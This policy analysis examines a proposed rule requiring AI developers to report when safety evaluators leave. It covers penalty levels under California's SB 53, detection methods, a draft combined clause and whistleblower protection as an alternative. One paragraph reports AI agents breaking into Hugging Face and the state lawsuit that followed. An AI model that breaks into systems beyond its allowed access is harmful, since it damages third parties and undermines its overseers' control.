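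A company that lawfully avoids the duty faces no penalty, so *F* is zero and filing pays only if *c* is no more than *a*. The company would still choose a $50,000 reorganization over a $100,000 notice. A drafter can respond by making avoidance more expensive, as the 12-month look-back period does. If keeping an evaluator in another job for a year wastes $300,000 of salary, filing is cheaper.

The drafter can also add an anti-avoidance clause, as many countries do in their tax laws. This would let the regulator ignore an arrangement that the company made mainly to escape the duty. The company would then still owe the notice, and the penalty would apply.

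### Penalties under existing laws

California's SB 53, as reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), sets a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity. The penalty applies to a large developer that does not send or publish a required document, does not report an incident, breaks its own safety framework or makes certain false statements about risk. Only the attorney general can sue for it, and developers with annual revenue of $500 million or less are exempt. If legislators added an exit-disclosure duty to the same chapter, failing to file a notice would probably carry the same maximum penalty.

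Legislators had considered larger sums. According to the California Assembly committee's analysis, late changes to the bill cut the maximum penalty from $10 million. An earlier California bill, which the governor vetoed, tied penalties to the cost of the computing used to train a model. They could reach 10 percent of that cost for a first violation and 30 percent for later ones, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. For a model that took $1 billion of computing to train, the penalty for a first violation could have been $100 million.

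The fine for retaliating against a whistleblower is much lower. LawAI points out that SB 53 left California's existing maximum at $10,000, which will not deter a company with revenue of over $500 million. A whistleblower can also sue for damages, which LawAI thinks could be a stronger deterrent.

Hospitals provide another comparison. Levine and Wolfe describe a 1999 model law written by a patient advocacy group and the directors of state medical boards. It would have fined a hospital up to $1,000 a day for each disciplinary action it did not report, with a maximum of $100,000.

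The table applies each maximum penalty to a missing departure notice, regardless of the offense it was written for. It shows how likely detection would have to be for filing to make financial sense, assuming avoidance costs $50,000.

| Maximum penalty | Notice that costs $100,000 | Notice that costs $5 million |
|---|---|---|
| $10,000 (SB 53, retaliation) | Filing never pays | Filing never pays |
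| $100,000 (model law for hospitals) | 50 percent | Filing never pays |
| $1 million (SB 53, most violations) | 5 percent | Filing never pays |
| $10 million (earlier version of SB 53) | 0.5 percent | 49.5 percent |
| $100 million (vetoed bill, $1 billion of computing) | 0.05 percent | About 5 percent |

A maximum penalty has little effect if regulators rarely impose it. The SEC did not fine Hewlett-Packard for leaving Tom Perkins's disagreement out of its filing. When the company settled, its general counsel said it believed it had acted properly (Ferguson, 2007, *Hewlett-Packard Settles with SEC*). Another company's lawyers could reasonably have concluded that a first omission would cost the company little more than legal fees.

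A hospital that does not report doctors can lose, for three years, its legal immunity for disciplining them. But the government must first find a substantial failure to report and give the hospital a chance to correct it, so a single missing report carries almost no risk. No hospital had lost its immunity by November 2008.

In a later case, a health system in the Northwest agreed to pay more than $22 million over allegations that two spine surgeons had exaggerated diagnoses and performed unnecessary operations. *Hospitals Underreport to NPDB, Creating Doubt* (2022) cites it as an example of hospitals failing to report problem doctors to the national database. But the settlement was over the surgeons' conduct, so it did little to raise the cost of not reporting.

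Modest fines may still do more than the formula predicts. Levine and Wolfe cite a federally funded study that found hospitals in states with strong penalties for not reporting were 40 percent more likely to have reported a doctor over five years than hospitals in states with none. For 100 typical city hospitals, that meant about 11 more reports. Yet state fines went no higher than $10,000, according to research from 1999. The study suggested that the threat of a fine may lead hospitals to report when the law is ambiguous. But it adjusted only for differences between hospitals, so the result could partly reflect more active medical boards in states with strong penalties.

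A state can use its general laws to seek more than a fixed fine. In November 2026 California sued OpenAI over its AI agents' July break-in at Hugging Face. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that the state wants a judge to order changes at the company and make it give up any profits from the practices at issue. OpenAI replied that the suit singled it out over a problem every major AI laboratory has identified. The caption of the complaint cites unfair competition and public nuisance law, not SB 53. But the suit followed a cyberattack on another company, and a state is unlikely to bring a case of that size over one missing notice.

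### How a regulator could find missing notices

Outsiders can sometimes detect violations without a regulator's help. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 when it released GPT-5.3-Codex. According to Fortune (2026), the group argued that OpenAI's safety framework required certain safeguards for a model with such high cybersecurity risk, and that the company did not appear to have them. OpenAI denied this, saying the safeguards were needed only if the model could also act autonomously over long periods. Fortune reports that OpenAI nevertheless called its own framework's wording "ambiguous".

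The Midas Project could make this accusation because OpenAI had published the framework and a safety report on the model. A confidential staff list would protect evaluators, but outside groups could not check it, so the regulator would have to do all the checking. The dispute also suggests how a company might defend a missing notice if the rule used words such as "regularly" or "materially reduced".

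The easiest check is to compare successive staff lists with payroll records and agency invoices. If someone was on the list in March and off the payroll in June, and the company filed no notice, the regulator should ask why. Many mismatches would be innocent. Suppose 2 percent of the 60 entries falsely suggest a departure each quarter because someone changed their name, moved to an affiliate or went on unpaid leave. The regulator would get about five false alarms a year from a company with nine real departures, and could settle most of them with an email. The check would still miss any evaluator whom the company never listed.

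The regulator might learn about unlisted safety staff from their former colleagues. It could ask each person who leaves, in confidence, whether the notice has the right dates and duties, and who else did the same work. If each of five people independently had a 20 percent chance of naming a particular unlisted colleague, the regulator would learn the name about two times in three. Some people would name engineers who had helped with one test, and a few might want to cause trouble for a former manager. The regulator should therefore treat each name as a reason to check work records.

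Random interviews would work poorly if the regulator chose people from the whole company. Suppose the company has left five evaluators off its list. Interviewing 100 of the 1,940 unlisted staff would give the regulator a 23 percent chance of finding at least one of them. If it interviewed 100 of the 300 unlisted staff who work directly on models, the chance would rise to 87 percent. The false alarms would mostly be engineers who sometimes run a safety test. If a tenth of the 300 did so, 100 interviews would produce about ten disputes over whether someone runs tests "regularly".

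The regulator could also look for companies that never file. This works for the invented company, but among 20 developers with ten safety staff each, four or five would file nothing in a typical year even if all of them were honest. An honest developer has only about a 1 percent chance of filing nothing for three years, so one that did would deserve attention, but three years is a long time to wait in this industry.

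The model law for hospitals would guard against missing reports by requiring a hospital's chief executive to report all disciplinary actions once a year or state that there were none. An AI developer could make the same kind of declaration about departures. A company that had forgotten to file a notice would then have to check, and one that had deliberately withheld a notice would have to make a false statement. If a named executive signed the declaration, the person deciding whether to report would share the risk.

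All of these checks depend on the regulator getting records. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI answered the state's subpoenas with a "smattering of publicly available information", blog posts and a few dozen redacted communications. OpenAI says it has dealt constructively with the attorney general's office. Whoever is right, a regulator should not have to start a dispute to get a staff list. The rule should require companies to provide routine records on fixed dates and let the regulator draw its own conclusions if a company withholds them.

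If the regulator examined one developer in four each year and had a 40 percent chance of finding any missing notice, *p* would be the 10 percent assumed earlier. Examining every developer would raise *p* to 40 percent, and may be practical because few companies train models this large. In January 2026, LawAI knew of only two developers above SB 53's computing threshold, though the number has probably grown since.

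### The clauses as one rule

Combining the earlier drafts creates a conflict. An evaluator departs when her safety work ends, even if she stays at the company. If she leaves altogether four months later, the company could argue that it has already reported her departure. It could therefore move people in a routine reorganization, file some dull notices and say nothing when they quit. The combined rule needs a second notice for these cases. It might read:

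> "Safety staff" means anyone who regularly does or contributes to testing the developer's models for danger, building or checking safeguards, or advising on or deciding whether a model is safe to train, use or release. This applies under any title or contract, whether they work for the developer, an affiliate or an agency, and for 12 months after they last do this work. Every three months, the developer must give the regulator a confidential list of its safety staff and their tasks, with payroll and agency records. It must show each person their entry, and report within ten days when it dissolves, merges or renames a listed team. A person departs when they first tell any manager that they have decided to leave, when the developer tells them or agrees with them that their work will end, or when their safety work ends or is materially reduced, whichever comes first and regardless of label,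 reason, title or pay. Leave does not count while the person has a right to return to the same work. The developer must file a notice within ten days, or before its next model release if that is sooner, and file again if a person whose safety work has ended leaves the developer within 12 months. The notice must give the relevant dates, the person's safety work and other departures from the same team in the past 12 months, but must not give a reason or describe performance, conduct or motives. The person must see the notice before filing and may correct it at any time. If the developer gives a reason in public, the person may inspect the records behind it and reply. Within 12 months of leaving, the person may tell the regulator in confidence that a safety disagreement contributed. The developer may not ask about this or pay for silence, and no agreement may prevent, delay or limit a filing.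 The developer must log and answer safety concerns, give testers the full results and the reasons for a release, and treat nobody worse for a concern raised in good faith. Each year, it must publish how many safety staff it had and how many joined and left, and a named executive must declare that it has filed every notice due, or that none was due. The regulator may disregard any arrangement made mainly to avoid a notice. If a change in the six months before a departure would otherwise remove the duty, the developer must show that the change had another main purpose. A court may impose a penalty of up to $1 million for each missing notice, or $10 million if the developer deliberately concealed a departure.

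The amounts in the last clause are illustrative. If avoiding the duty costs $50,000 and carries a 10 percent chance of detection, a $1 million penalty makes filing cheaper than avoidance for any notice that costs up to $150,000. That limit is not far above the $100,000 example, so the regulator would have to keep notices routine or improve its checks. The larger penalty raises the limit to $1.05 million.

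Clause 9 adapts a provision of SB 53. Under that law, an employee who sues over retaliation must first show that whistleblowing contributed to the company's action. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have done the same anyway. Clause 9 is easier on the company because it does not set such a high standard of proof.

The table applies the combined rule to each strategy from the earlier sections.

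| Company's strategy | What the rule does | What the company could still do |
|---|---|---|
| Change someone's title | Covers the work and shows people their entries | Dispute what "regularly" means |
| Use an affiliate or agency | Covers any form of contract | Buy test results from an independent firm |
| Move the person first | Requires a notice then and another on a later exit | Keep the person for more than a year |
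| Delay the exit date | Uses the earliest event | Pay people to stay until after a launch |
| Call the exit mutual, or let a contract expire | Covers every kind of exit | Very little |
| Record a harmless reason | Lets only the leaver mention a disagreement | Hope that the leaver says nothing |
| Speak to the press first | Gives the leaver the records and a right to reply | Brief reporters anonymously |
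| Keep concerns out of writing | Logs concerns and covers every departure | Hold the real discussion before the review |
| Hire fewer critics | Publishes staff numbers | Choose someone else for another stated reason |

### Gaps that open when others close

Covering agency staff closes one gap, but it could encourage a developer to buy its testing as a finished service. If five evaluators at an independent testing firm quit in protest, the developer has no staff departures to report. Extending the duty to the firm's employees might discourage outside testing, which legislators generally want. SB 53, for example, requires large developers to explain how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks. It seems better to leave out the firm's staff and require the developer to report when a testing contract ends early. That rule would still not cover cases where a firm objected to a launch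 but stayed silent and kept the contract.

High penalties can also produce too many notices. A cautious company might list 300 people instead of 60 and file about 45 notices a year instead of nine, which would make a rise in safety departures much harder to see. A company with something to hide could list extra people on purpose, without leaving anyone out. The task list in clause 2 would help the regulator only if its descriptions were accurate.

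The anti-avoidance clause brings back the question of motive that the reason-neutral trigger was meant to remove. If the company moves 20 people for ordinary business reasons, one or two of them will leave within six months at the usual rate, and the company may have to explain why it moved them. An honest company should have planning documents, but a dishonest one that prepared well might have them too. The clause is therefore best kept for cases missed by the more specific clauses, which depend on dates and duties rather than motive.

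Better enforcement can do little to stop companies from avoiding critics when they hire. A manager who turns down a critic has not skipped a required report, so *F* is zero however good the regulator's checks are. Clause 9 doesn't help either, because the company has no departure to report. Legislators could require a minimum number of safety staff, but the company could fill those jobs with people who never object.

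### Protecting whistleblowers without a filing duty

Some legislators might prefer protecting people who speak up to imposing a reporting duty with ten clauses. In *Protecting AI Whistleblowers*, Bullock and Arnold (2025) support the federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act partly because it "imposes no affirmative obligations on affected companies". A company complies by not retaliating against people who lawfully report dangers or violations. It doesn't have to keep a staff list, work out when someone departed or meet a deadline, so it has fewer terms to exploit.

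Bullock and Arnold also point to the SEC's whistleblower program, which had awarded more than $2.2 billion to more than 444 people since 2012, an average of about $5 million each. This shows that insiders can provide valuable information even in a heavily regulated industry. But the SEC both pays and protects whistleblowers, so a law that only banned retaliation might produce fewer reports.

Companies can try to avoid a ban on retaliation too, for example by citing a missed deadline as the reason for dismissing a whistleblower. SB 53's burden of proof, which clause 9 adapts, makes this harder. A judge can also order temporary relief while a case continues, and must consider whether the employee's treatment would scare colleagues out of speaking up. An employee who wins can recover legal fees, but these remedies only help employees who are willing to bring a case.

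The larger weakness is that somebody has to come forward. LawAI's *How to design AI whistleblower legislation* says many people with valuable information will not do so by default. It also warns that companies can defeat a whistleblower law with broad confidentiality agreements unless the law makes those agreements unenforceable, as the federal bill would.

Under a filing duty, the regulator would know whom to ask. Suppose two people leave the invented company over safety in a usual year, and each has a 20 percent chance of contacting the regulator under a whistleblower law. The regulator would have a 36 percent chance of hearing from at least one of them. If it learned of the departures from a filing and contacted both people, and each had a 50 percent chance of speaking, that chance would be 75 percent. In a bad year with six such departures, the chance would be 74 percent with the whistleblower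 law alone and 98 percent with the filing duty. Whistleblower protection alone would therefore work much better in a bad year, when the information matters most.

This comparison also leaves out people who report a danger while still in their jobs. A whistleblower law can protect them, but a departure notice comes too late to help. If legislators could pass only one of the two laws, whistleblower protection would probably be the better choice. A duty to report departures would add most where former staff would answer a regulator's questions but would never contact the regulator first.
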